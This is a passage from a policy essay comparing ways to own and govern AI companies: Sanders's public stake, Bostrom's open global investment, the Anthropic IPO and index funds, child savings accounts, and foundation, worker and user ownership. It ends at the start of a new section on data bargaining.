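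This is Sanders's best argument for shares, but the companies' political power is also an obstacle to his own bill. A company strong enough to defeat a safety law can probably defeat a law that takes half its stock. Sanders complained that AI companies can spend money against their political opponents in elections, and they would presumably spend far more to stop his bill than to stop a testing requirement. Public ownership could protect democracy from powerful companies only if a legislature created it before they became that powerful, or during a crisis that weakened them.

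Public opinion may be moving toward public ownership. In a 2026 Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported making AI companies hand over half their shares to a publicly owned fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points.

The question's wording could change the level of support much more, as Stanciuc acknowledges. "Public" ownership sounds as if the respondent would be an owner. A question about giving the federal government control of half the AI industry would describe nearly the same policy and might well get less support. A question that mentioned retirement savings might also get less support, since many people's pension funds own shares in Alphabet or Nvidia and would lose part of their value. The result shows that the basic idea is popular, but it doesn't show that two-thirds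 of Americans would accept the whole bill.

### When the regulator is a shareholder

Apart from any stake it might hold in the AI companies, the government "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," as DeHaven puts it. Suppose a safety agency wants to hold back a model, and doing so would reduce the value of AI companies by $100 billion. A fund that owned 5% of them would lose $5 billion, or $15 per American, and hardly anyone would notice. With a 50% stake, the loss would be $50 billion, or $147 per American, and voters might blame the agency if the fund's yearly payments fell as a result.

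*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the same worry about even the smaller stake. But the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in federal tax, which gives it a larger interest in AI profits than a 5% shareholding would, and it regulates profitable companies anyway. Shares add a price that everyone can watch every day. Presidents rarely boast about a company's tax payments, but Trump regularly boasts about Intel's rising stock, as Primack notes.

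Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the bill would also give the government a reason to never let the companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could still pay for one with other money. Congress would be under strong pressure to do so, because the government would own half of a $14 trillion industry and millions of people would be expecting a check.

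The risk would also be highly concentrated. Sanders's office says that the companies, rather than the government, would bear the losses if their shares fell, and taxpayers would indeed lose nothing they had paid for. But if a state had begun to fund schools from the payments and AI stocks fell by 60%, it would have to find the money elsewhere, probably during a recession. On the other hand, AI shares could work as insurance. If AI replaces many workers, their wages will disappear just as the shares become most valuable, so a fund that held only AI shares might be safer than a diversified one for someone whose job is at risk.

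### Who would cast the votes?

The commissioners in Sanders's bill could promote safety, but they could also press a company to build a data center in a politically important state or to change how its chatbot answered questions about the president. The bill offers some protection against this. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, couldn't own AI shares, and would have to publish their votes at least every three months. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But the Supreme Court has struck down similar limits at some other agencies, so a president might be able to dismiss commissioners who wouldn't cooperate.

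The representatives would also vote at competing companies. US law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors, because the companies might agree to raise prices or slow down together. American Action Forum, a center-right research group, doubts that representatives with identical instructions could avoid coordinating, even though the bill forbids it.

That ban creates a problem for Sanders as well. One of the best reasons to own shares in every AI company would be to get them all to wait for safety tests at the same time, so that none lost customers by being careful. But companies compete partly on release dates, so a joint delay would probably count as the coordination that the bill prohibits. Congress could write an exception for safety, as long as companies couldn't also use it as an excuse for high prices.

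A simpler solution is to give the fund non-voting shares, a class Anthropic already has. The public would get the same dividends and growth without politicians choosing directors. But an administration could still use its other powers to pressure the companies. When the government bought shares in Intel, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The pressure described in the board papers came from the government's power over grants and customers, which it had before it owned any shares.

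Congress could hand the fund to independent professionals with fixed terms, tell them to seek a good return, and bar them from talking to safety regulators about the companies. They could vote in the same proportions as other shareholders, or only on a short list of questions, such as whether a company may abandon its public mission. These rules would make the fund harder to misuse, but would also remove most of the democratic control that Sanders and Furendal want. That loss is reasonable if the main aim is to give everyone some of the money. If the aim is instead to let the public stop a dangerous model, a law that applies to every developer would also cover companies in which the fund owns nothing.

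## Would wider private shareholding spread the gains, at home and abroad?

A government could help people, including foreigners, buy shares themselves instead of holding shares on their behalf in a public fund. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes one version of this idea. Under open global investment, companies would build AGI, anyone in the world could buy their shares, and the host country would regulate the companies but promise not to take them over. Bostrom thinks the world is already fairly close to this model. He isn't highly confident in it, but he wants people to be able to compare it with other plans.

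### How it would work

Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company, AGI Corp, which sells its shares on a stock exchange. Individuals, charities and governments anywhere can buy them, even in countries that compete with the United States, though a cap might limit any one country to about 20% of the company. In one version, anybody can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Only citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI can buy Class B shares, which have ten votes each, or Class C shares, which have 1,000. A government that wanted its citizens to have much influence would therefore have to accept the rules.

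The United States would keep its power to regulate AGI Corp, so it could block a product or halt the development of new models until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. It might also subsidize AGI Corp and hold back the company's rivals. A company with no close rival could more easily pause for safety tests, but it could also charge its customers more. Bostrom doesn't say whether one company or several would be better.

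Governments can break promises, so Bostrom suggests several ways to deter a seizure. Congress could write the promises into laws and treaties. AGI Corp could keep some data centers and intellectual property abroad, where American officials couldn't easily reach them. It could also build data centers that shut down unless enough foreign governments regularly send them a coded message. If nine countries held keys and the computers needed messages from four of them, it would take six countries withholding their messages to shut the computers down. Bostrom also hopes that rich and powerful shareholders would defend the company, because a seizure would cost them money.

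### Why not a government project?

Bostrom compares his model with three others. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. CERN is a European physics laboratory that many governments jointly fund. Intelsat began as a treaty organization that built a worldwide satellite network. Its members' votes depended mostly on how much they invested in it and used it.

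| Model for AGI | Who would own it | Bostrom's main objections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | One government | Leaves out 95.8% of the world's people, and could give a few officials extreme power |
| CERN | Many governments jointly | Slow to set up, and hard to protect from spies with staff from many countries |
| Intelsat | Governments, roughly in proportion to what they pay | Needs a treaty and a great deal of public money |
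| Open global investment | Anyone who buys shares | People in poor countries would have little influence |

His best argument is that if AGI is only a few years away, a company may build it before governments can negotiate a treaty, agree on a budget and hire a competitive research team. Stock exchanges and company law, by contrast, already exist, and governments could add international safety rules later. Investors have put over $430 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic without any treaty since he wrote the paper, which supports part of this argument.

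He concedes that some countries might prefer an Intelsat for AGI. They might find a partnership of governments more legitimate than an American corporation, and they could probably negotiate better tax terms. None of the four models would stop other countries from building their own AI. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up a rival network.

### People who can't afford shares

One objection is that people need savings to buy shares. Bostrom reports that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded US shares, compared with about 35% of all US wealth. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, 42% of American families owned no shares, even through a retirement account. Worldwide, the richest 1% own almost half of all wealth, and Bostrom thinks shares are probably distributed even more unequally.

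He replies that the alternatives are worse. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a *Gini coefficient* of 0.90 to 0.92. This measure of inequality is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If the United States nationalized AI and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 4.2% of humanity would own everything and everyone else nothing.

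This comparison assumes that a nationalized project would share nothing abroad. If Americans kept a fraction 1 − *s* of the gains and divided the rest equally among all other people, the coefficient would be

0.958 − *s*.

With *s* at 5%, it comes to 0.908, about the same as for open investment. Bostrom reasonably adds that governments would tax AI profits under his model and could spend some of the revenue on foreign aid, but a government that owned the whole industry could do that too, though it might not want to.

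A single figure for the world also doesn't show who would gain. A German engineer with a pension would do better under open investment, while an American cleaner with no savings would do better if her government owned the industry and paid everyone equally. A farmer in Malawi would probably get nothing from either arrangement unless somebody bought shares for him or sent him money. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for people like the farmer. They could, but they would have to find the money, and open investment gives them no new source of it.

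### Who could buy Anthropic?

Most people couldn't buy shares in Anthropic before November 2026, even if they had savings. US law has long reserved most private share sales for institutions and fairly wealthy people, roughly those who earn over $200,000 a year or own more than $1 million besides their home. According to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic also warned people to assume that any public offer of its shares before the listing was invalid.

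The people who got shares early became very rich. *Fortune* reported that the venture capital firm Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion, about 16 times as much, and that the IPO would make the average Anthropic employee worth over $40 million. At the IPO price, the company's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. For someone who bought at that price to make 16 times her money, Anthropic would have to be worth almost $18 trillion, or more if it diluted her stake by issuing new shares.

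Before Anthropic's IPO, individual investors could already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, and in SpaceX after it went public in June, but those companies also own large businesses besides AI. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, slightly overstates the change in writing that the sale gave individual investors access to frontier AI for the first time.

In October, Anthropic was considering setting aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors. It may have had a commercial reason to do so. An analyst quoted by Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, called their money "less sensitive to price", so including them can help a company sell its shares for more. Small investors ended up with about 15%, according to Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). Bercea, who read the final prospectus, says only that the figure was under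 20%.

Fifteen percent of 980 million shares is 147 million, or about 1.1% of the company. Each of the seven founders owns more than that. Even if Anthropic had sold every share in the IPO to small investors, they would have owned only about 8%.

Small investors who didn't get shares in the offering had to buy them on the exchange, where the first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026) and the next day at $88.91. At that price, $1,000 of shares bought in the offering was worth $1,071, while $1,000 of shares bought in the first trade was worth $797.

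Jay Ritter estimates that Anthropic could have raised roughly $20 billion more in its IPO by charging what the market would pay (cited in Tully, 2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*). Most of that difference went to large investors, because they received most of the shares. A company that wanted to spread the gains could sell more of the offering to small investors, although they would also bear more of the loss if the price fell.

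### What index funds add

Many people own shares they didn't choose, through pension plans that invest in *index funds*, which buy a little of every company on a list. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects such funds to give many Americans a stake in Anthropic over time. The stake may be tiny at first, because index funds usually hold each company in proportion to the value of its freely traded shares, and only about 8% of Anthropic's shares were on sale in the IPO.

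Those shares were worth about $94 billion at the IPO price. If all the freely traded shares in a broad US index were worth $70 trillion, a saver with $1,000 in a fund that tracks the index would own about $1.34 of Anthropic. If every Anthropic share traded freely, she would own about $16. The exact amount depends on each index's rules. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios expected SpaceX's listing to show investors how some new index rules worked.

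The amount of Anthropic that ordinary savers own through index funds should rise over the next year. Anthropic's employees and early investors agreed not to sell most of their shares immediately, and Bercea reports that these restrictions end in stages, the last of them by November 18, 2027. As more shares trade freely, index funds will have to buy more of them. But savers will acquire part of their larger stake by buying insiders' shares at the market price.

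Savers who own shares through index funds also don't usually vote on them, because the fund managers do. Bostrom cites a 2017 study which found that three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, controlled about a quarter of the votes at America's 500 largest listed companies. He compares this to electing representatives, which makes it sound more democratic than it is, since someone with $1 million in a fund counts a thousand times as much as someone with $1,000, and someone with no savings doesn't count at all.

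### An account for every child

People without savings can own shares if somebody gives them some. Under a US law of July 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into a low-fee index fund of US shares, and the child can't normally withdraw it before the year she turns 18. Senator Cory Booker has proposed "baby bonds", which would pay as much as $2,000 a year into a child's account, with the largest payments going to the poorest families.

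Sam Altman suggested something similar for adults in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year, and every adult citizen would receive some of those shares, along with cash from a tax on land. Unlike a public wealth fund, this would let each person decide whether to keep the shares.

Suppose a girl born in 2027 gets $1,000 and her fund grows by 7% a year. On her eighteenth birthday, the account holds

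$1,000 × 1.07¹⁸ = $3,380.

That would pay for a used car or part of a year at college, though inflation will have reduced its value. The law lets her parents and others together contribute up to $5,000 a year. If they contribute the full amount at the end of each of the 18 years, she will have about $173,000, or 51 times as much. Accounts that start out equal can therefore end up very unequal. Booker's plan deals with this better because it gives poorer children more.

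A broad index fund also gives a child only limited exposure to AI. In the next table, AI companies make up a fifth of the fund, and all other shares triple in value by the time she is 18.

| What the $1,000 buys | AI shares grow tenfold | AI shares lose 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad index fund | $4,400 | $2,420 |
| AI companies only | $10,000 | $100 |

The index fund is the sensible choice for most children, even though holding only AI shares would better insure them against AI taking over most jobs.

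At about 3.6 million births a year, the government's deposits cost roughly $3.6 billion annually, which is cheap for a national program, but they take years to help anyone. If AI replaces the girl's parents at work in 2030, she still can't use the money until 2045. Accounts for adults would help sooner, but adults who need cash may sell their shares at a bad price. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and much of the wealth ended up with a small group of buyers. A ban on early sales would prevent this but would also stop people from using the money in an emergency.

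### Would shareholders take too much risk?

Another objection to Bostrom's model is about control. A company's owners collect the profits from a dangerous product, but everyone bears the harm if it goes wrong. Suppose Tern's value has grown to $1 trillion. Releasing a new model would add $10 billion to that value but carry a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the world $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, or $6.25 for each of 8 billion people.

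The release raises the value of every shareholding by 1%. If the harm fell equally on everyone, each person would expect to lose $6.25, so anyone with more than $625 of Tern shares would expect to gain overall. If all 8 billion people owned equal stakes of $125, each would expect to gain only $1.25 from their shares, and they would vote against the release. Spreading shares among many investors would not be enough to change the vote, because people with more than $625 invested would still hold nearly all the shares.

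Bostrom expects shareholders in an AGI company to care about more than profit, because its products would affect the rest of their lives. This would certainly matter if they thought an accident might kill them or wipe out their other investments. But shareholders who didn't believe warnings of such an accident would still vote to release the product, and at the leading companies the founders would usually have more votes than other shareholders anyway.

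Bostrom's main safeguard is regulation, since the host government could forbid the release. But he admits that AI may advance too quickly for ordinary rules, and that officials might need to work inside the company or sit on a board that monitors it continuously. That would make this ownership model much safer, and would also give the government a bigger part in running the company. Bostrom is open to that, and even to a public-private partnership short of outright nationalization, but he thinks shareholders might then need extra protection.

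Some critics worry that open investment would be hard to replace once its shareholders had become enormously rich. The online post *open global investment comparisons and critique* stresses that Bostrom means it as a temporary system, to keep development reasonably safe and peaceful while people work out something better. He intends it mainly for the years before full superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and thinks governance may need fundamental changes after that. But his protections for shareholders could make those changes harder.

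### Can foreigners trust the host country?

Foreign investors would also have to trust the United States, which already has many ways to pressure a company without buying or seizing it. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets a president require companies to put government orders first. According to Bercea's account of Anthropic's prospectus, the Department of War suggested in early 2026 that it might use this law to make Anthropic drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

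Bostrom's theory is that influential shareholders discourage this sort of thing. But the government made the threat even though Amazon and Google already owned large stakes in Anthropic. One threat doesn't refute the theory, especially since the government didn't seize the company. It suggests, though, that shareholders are better at protecting a company's profits than its principles, because a company that accepts more military work might even become more valuable.

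The protections against seizure could also reduce safety. If American officials wanted to shut down a dangerous model, they would need to reach every computer running it, including those that AGI Corp had put abroad so that the US government couldn't seize them. Copies in more countries would also give spies more places to steal the model from. Bostrom says that security concerns should limit how far the company spreads its data centers, and the limit would probably be strict.

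A promise of no special taxes would also be expensive for Americans who own no shares. Passing Sanders's bill would break that promise, and even a much smaller tax aimed only at AI companies might break it. A better promise would be that foreigners will pay the same taxes as American shareholders. That would still protect them from discrimination while letting Congress tax a windfall.

### What people in other countries could receive

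Foreigners could buy into Anthropic's IPO through public offerings in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and parts of the European Economic Area. These are nearly all rich countries. People elsewhere can now buy the shares if a broker will sell them, but most of the world's poor have no money to invest.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways to include them. Only one involves owning AI companies, and only in one of its forms.

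| What countries receive | Examples | Ownership of AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, data, skilled staff | No |
| Access to AI systems | Lower prices, free models to download | No |
| Money | Company donations, foreign aid, a global fund | Only if a public body buys shares and pays out the dividends |

Resources for building AI could do the most to make countries less dependent on American and Chinese companies, but they are expensive, and governments that restrict chip exports for security reasons may refuse to share them. Cheaper access to AI would reach more people. In early 2025, a month of moderate use of one of Anthropic's models through its developer service cost about $18, which was 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have fallen quickly, so Dennis and colleagues think access may spread without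 much help. But cheap AI is of little use to someone without electricity or an internet connection, and wider access also makes powerful systems available to criminals.

Money is the most flexible option because people can spend it on whatever they need most. Rich countries could tax AI profits and increase their foreign aid without creating any new institution. But in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries gave more than the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income. Whatever form the help takes, powerful countries can also threaten to withdraw it to get their way on other matters.

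Shares could make poor countries less dependent on donors' yearly decisions. Dennis and colleagues describe an international body that would buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and distribute the dividends around the world. Its income would tend to rise as AI companies became more profitable, which is also when AI might do the most damage to other countries' industries. If the body owned the shares outright, a donor who lost interest couldn't take them back.

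Such a fund would have to be huge to make much difference. One percent of Anthropic cost about $11 billion at the IPO price. If a fund with that stake paid out 4% a year, split among the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty, each would get about 63 cents a year. To pay them $50 a year, it would need $875 billion of shares. Donors could instead give away the $11 billion immediately, about $16 per person. The shares would eventually be worth more if Anthropic grew enormously, but a family that needs food or medicine this year would be better off with the cash.

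## Could foundations, workers or users own an AI company?

Farmers jointly own many of the companies that sell American wheat and oranges, lawyers own the firms they work for, and nobody owns the charity Oxfam. Yet investors own nearly all large technology companies. The Yale law professor Henry Hansmann explains this pattern in *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006) by comparing the costs of each kind of ownership.

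### Why investors usually own companies

Hansmann observes that a company nearly always belongs to one of the groups that already deal with it, namely its lenders, workers, suppliers or customers. Ownership protects that group, because a company has little reason to cheat its owners. Early in the twentieth century, American farmers couldn't check what was in the fertilizer they bought, and sellers took advantage. The farmers responded by setting up their own fertilizer companies. Investors regained most of that business once buyers could verify the quality, partly because of federal disclosure rules.

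Hansmann calls the losses that people suffer when they deal with a company they don't own the *costs of contracting*. They tend to be high when people face a monopoly, can't switch without losing money, or can't judge what they are getting. But owning a company also has costs, because the owners must bear its risks, supervise its managers and agree with one another. If *O*ⱼ is the cost of ownership by group *j*, and *C*ᵢⱼ is what it costs group *i* to deal with a company that *j* owns, the best owner is the group with the lowest

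*O*ⱼ + Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ.

The table applies this to Tern, with invented costs in millions of dollars a year.

| Owners | Cost of owning | Investors' contracting costs | Workers' contracting costs | Customers' contracting costs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Workers | 20 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| Customers | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 180 |

Investors are the cheapest owners for Tern because it needs so much of their money. If workers owned Tern, they could take big risks with borrowed money, keep any profits and leave the lenders with the losses. Lenders would expect this and charge higher interest.

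Now suppose Tern makes only a scheduling tool for 20 similar hospitals. It needs little outside money, so investors' contracting costs fall from 100 to 5. The hospitals want much the same thing, so their cost of owning falls from 60 to 10. The total cost is then 60 if investors own Tern, 55 if workers do and 35 if the hospitals do, so the hospitals should own it.

Hansmann thinks disagreement among owners is often the decisive problem. Farmers' cooperatives usually sell a single crop, and worker-owned firms usually give ownership to people who do similar jobs. Investors who hold the same class of shares have less to disagree about, since they mostly want the shares to be worth more.

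At a leading AI company, the theory therefore favors ownership by investors. Star engineers can leave for a rival, so they don't need to own the company to get fair pay. Users can switch too, and they are far too varied to agree on much. Users would have a stronger case for ownership if one company drove out its rivals. They also can't easily tell whether a model is safe. Hansmann finds that nonprofits often arise when customers can't check what they are getting and are too scattered to be owners, although a nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares.

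The theory leaves out people who have no dealings with the company. If criminals use Tern's model to rob someone who has never heard of Tern, her loss is not in the table. Investor ownership could therefore be the cheapest arrangement for everyone who deals with an AI company and still be bad for the public.

### What Danish foundations have achieved

A nonprofit can't sell shares, but it can own a company that does. This is called *foundation ownership*, and Denmark has the most experience with it. Foundations control the country's three largest companies: the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the shipping group Maersk and the brewer Carlsberg. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) estimates that foundation-owned companies make up 70% of the value of the Danish stock market but only 5% of employment.

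A founder typically gives the foundation shares and can never take them back. The foundation's board appoints the company's directors, usually together with the minority investors, and spends the dividends on causes such as research or art. Most of these boards choose their own successors. A government agency checks that they follow the law and the founder's charter. It can replace a board but can't overrule business decisions.

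Foundation-owned companies tend to last longer than others. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of them with other Danish companies and estimated a 30% chance of surviving past 40 years, against 10% for the others. This overstates the difference, because founders often set up the foundation when the company is already about 30 years old, and companies that failed earlier never got one. But among companies that reached 30, a gap remains: by age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others. Even this gap may partly reflect founders choosing foundation ownership for companies that were already unusually stable.

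The evidence on the profits of foundation-owned companies is mixed for small companies and fairly good for large ones. One study that Thomsen reviews found that from 2000 to 2012, large foundation-owned companies earned more on their assets than other large companies, while small ones earned less than other small companies. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) found that listed companies around the world with foundation owners did at least as well as similar companies. They did especially well in industries where outsiders struggle to judge the product, such as life sciences. This is somewhat encouraging for AI.

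Schröder and Thomsen don't claim that the foundations caused the good results. Several such foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for the research. That is a reason to want other researchers to replicate the findings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The main weakness of foundation ownership is slower growth. Block and Fathollahi (2022), in *Foundation ownership and firm growth*, matched 204 foundation-owned companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with 204 others. Sales at the foundation-owned companies grew 2.33% less a year, and the gap was widest among the fastest growers. If that means percentage points, a foundation-owned company that started at the same size as a rival growing 10% a year would be about a fifth smaller than the rival after ten years. A brewer can survive that, but AI companies can grow much faster. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew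 twelvefold in one year, and a developer that grew much more slowly than its rivals might lose its best researchers.

Foundation owners may also behave better. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) found that listed companies with foundation owners had higher environmental and social scores than similar companies. These scores cover things like carbon emissions, so they are weak evidence of whether a foundation would hold back a dangerous model.

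### How much a foundation can give, and how much it can build

Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded €1.6 billion in grants and charitable investments in 2025, according to its *Apply for grants*. That was about 45 times as much as the OpenAI Foundation, which was only beginning to give on a large scale, gave. Critics of OpenAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, that the Novo Nordisk Foundation also has a fully independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants.

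Even so, €1.6 billion was only about 1.7% of the €93 billion that its investment company, Novo Holdings, managed at the end of the year. A year earlier, it had managed €142 billion. The 34% fall was mainly due to a drop in Novo Nordisk's share price, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled*. A foundation that must keep control of one company can't sell most of its shares when they look expensive, so the causes it supports depend heavily on how well that company does. Novo Holdings has reduced this risk by investing elsewhere. Over the past ten years, about half of its results came from other investments, according to Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*.

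Even this foundation could not pay for a leading AI company by itself. Novo Holdings (2026) reports income and investment returns of €2.8 billion for 2025, about $3.2 billion. Anthropic's commitments for the 12 months from September 2026 are 22 times that amount. Selling everything Novo Holdings managed at the end of 2025 would have raised about $107 billion, less than Anthropic raised from selling shares in November.

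An AI company owned by a foundation would therefore need outside investors, and the foundation could stay in control only if its shares had extra votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation already holds most of the votes in its main companies with a minority of the shares, according to the *Novo Nordisk Foundation* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Thomsen writes that big investors in Denmark have refused for decades to buy new shares with weaker votes. Anthropic's share sale showed that American investors don't mind them. But extra votes wouldn't stop new shares from diluting the foundation's claim on profits.

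Thomsen and colleagues say foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their growth from their own cash. This suggests that founders should hand over their shares to a foundation after the most expensive years of building, though by then investors may own most of the company. Founders could promise the shares in advance, but the promise would have to be binding.

Smaller projects are much easier for foundations to fund. A foundation with €1.6 billion a year to give could fund dozens of specialized models for finding drugs or reading medical scans. The Novo Nordisk Foundation paid most of the initial cost of Gefion, a roughly $100 million Danish AI supercomputer.

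### The American limit on foundations

American founders can't simply copy Carlsberg, because in 1969 Congress limited how much of a business a *private foundation* may own. Charities funded by one family or company usually have this legal status. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, Congress wanted to stop people from keeping control of a business by moving it into their own foundation.

A private foundation and its insiders may together hold no more than 20% of a company's votes, according to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*. Insiders include major donors, the foundation's managers and their families. Suppose Tern has one class of shares and is worth $1 billion, and its founders give all their shares, 60% of the company, to a private foundation. The foundation has five years to sell at least 40% of the company, worth $400 million. If it doesn't, it owes a yearly tax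 of 10% of the excess, or $40 million. If it still doesn't sell, it eventually owes a further tax of 200% of the excess, or $800 million.

The Internal Revenue Code has several exceptions. The last row of the table also draws on a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that explains the code.

| What the foundation may own | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 35% of votes, including insiders' shares | Somebody unrelated to the foundation controls the company |
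| Any number of non-voting shares | Insiders hold no more than 20% of the votes |
| Up to 2% of the votes and of the total value | None, but related foundations' shares count too |
| A business closely related to its charitable purpose | The work itself must serve that purpose |
| All the voting shares | It didn't buy them, it receives the profits within 120 days of the year's end, and donors and their families stay out of control |

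The exception for wholly owned companies would allow a foundation to control Tern, but it suits an AI developer poorly. Tern couldn't sell voting shares to anyone else, and apart from reasonable reserves, it would have to pay out profits it needed for data centers. The exception for non-voting shares is a more promising way to spread the money. A foundation could hold non-voting shares that entitled it to half of Tern's profits, as long as the founders and other insiders held few votes. A company like Meta, whose founder has most of the votes, wouldn't qualify if he were also the foundation's main donor.

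The OpenAI Foundation avoids the limit because it is legally a public charity, as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. Founders can also use a *perpetual purpose trust*, which holds a company permanently for a stated purpose, as the outdoor clothing company Patagonia does. The limit generally doesn't apply to such a trust because it isn't a charity, but the founders get no charitable tax deduction for what they put in.

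The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for making AI companies more democratic, prefers purpose trusts to nonprofit parents because trusts seem better at locking in a company's values. It concedes that such companies usually need positive cash flow before they can raise money, and that investors are still wary. Congress could relax the limit on foundations for those with independent boards, as Thomsen would probably like. That would solve the legal problem, but the foundation would still have to find the money.

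### Could the workers own it?

In a worker cooperative, employees own the company and usually have one vote each. In an employee trust, trustees hold the shares for whoever works there at the time, as at the British retailer John Lewis. Hansmann finds that worker ownership works best where colleagues do similar jobs and need little expensive equipment. Investment banks used to belong to their partners, but many turned to outside investors, perhaps because they needed more capital.

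A leading AI company needs far more capital than an investment bank did in those days. To match the $117 billion that Anthropic raised in November, 5,000 employees would have to pay $23.4 million each. They could borrow some of the money, but lenders would worry about the same kind of gamble that makes worker ownership expensive in the table.

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and AI chips, shows that a very large technology company can raise money from its staff. It says its employees own nearly all of it through a trade union committee, and it spends more than $20 billion a year on research. But its example probably doesn't show that a new AI company could do the same, because Huawei built up its profits over decades in other businesses. Outside researchers also dispute whether the employees' shares give them any real control.

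Worker ownership would also do little for the public. If 5,000 workers equally owned a company worth $1.2 trillion, each would have $240 million. This would spread the wealth more widely than if a single founder held it, but a translator who lost her job to AI would get none of it. Ordinary staff shares at Anthropic have already concentrated wealth among employees in this way, though to a lesser degree. An employee trust would at least stop early employees from leaving with a fortune in shares, but it would also make hiring harder, because rivals could offer researchers shares they could keep.

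The better argument for giving workers power is that they know what is happening inside the company, and may notice a model behaving oddly long before the directors do. The Collective Intelligence Project points to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. It also praises Germany's system of *codetermination*, which gives workers seats on the boards of large companies whether or not they own shares.

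Codetermination, in which workers elect some of a company's directors, needs no new capital, so an AI company could adopt it right away. But the Collective Intelligence Project warns that employees who stand to make a lot of money, as many at OpenAI did in 2023, can't always be relied on to protect the public. Worker directors who held no shares would be more independent, but few AI researchers would agree to hold none.

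Cooperatives make more sense for companies that adapt existing models. Thirty engineers who build software for schools could start one with $3 million, or $100,000 each, and rent computing power. They would do similar work and could judge one another's performance, much like partners in a law firm.

### Could the users own it?

A user cooperative would share the gains through prices. If a company without serious rivals could charge $190 a month for a tool, a cooperative could charge $20, or charge $190 and return the surplus to its members. Communities in the American West set up electricity cooperatives for a similar reason, since a town rarely has two sets of power lines and a private supplier would face little competition.

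Users have the least reason to own an AI company while several are competing for their business. Once one company has won, users would have more reason to buy it, but by then it may be worth trillions of dollars. Even to match Anthropic's November share sales, 100 million users would have to pay $1,170 each. Some would gladly pay that, but a cooperative limited to them would leave out most of the people it was meant to help.

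Business customers could raise the money more easily, because a thousand large companies could do it by paying $117 million each. Visa began in a similar way, when Bank of America sold its card system to the banks that used it. Bank of America had created the card and licensed it to those banks, which worried that depending on it would give Bank of America too much power over them. Companies that build products on someone else's AI model have the same worry, since the developer could raise its prices or start selling a competing product.

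The banks mostly wanted Visa to move payments reliably, but AI customers want very different things from one another. A film studio and a drug company would probably disagree about what to train next, and two rival drug companies might each try to keep the best tools from the other. Joint ownership by competitors can also break competition law. MasterCard, another card network owned by its member banks, sold shares to investors in 2006 under threat of an antitrust case. If the thousand companies kept their savings as profit, most of the gain would go to their shareholders.

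Users could benefit from owning an AI company without running it. Hansmann notes that the policyholders who formally own many American life insurers have almost no influence over them, but are better off than if somebody else could profit by cheating them. He also describes democratic governments as a kind of consumer cooperative for everyone in a territory. By that reasoning, a public AI service would be the simplest way for all users to own an AI company, although taxpayers would have to pay for the data centers.

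The Collective Intelligence Project suggests several ways to give users a voice without asking them for money. A council that included members of the public could hold a seat on the board, or review hard cases under a contract, as Meta's Oversight Board does for Facebook posts. Juries of experts could judge how serious a bad test result was. An outside group could hold a *golden share*, which would let it block specific violations of the company's mission. The golden share is the strongest of these, because a company can ignore a council whose decisions aren't binding. None of them would give the public any of the profits.

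### Could people bargain with their data?

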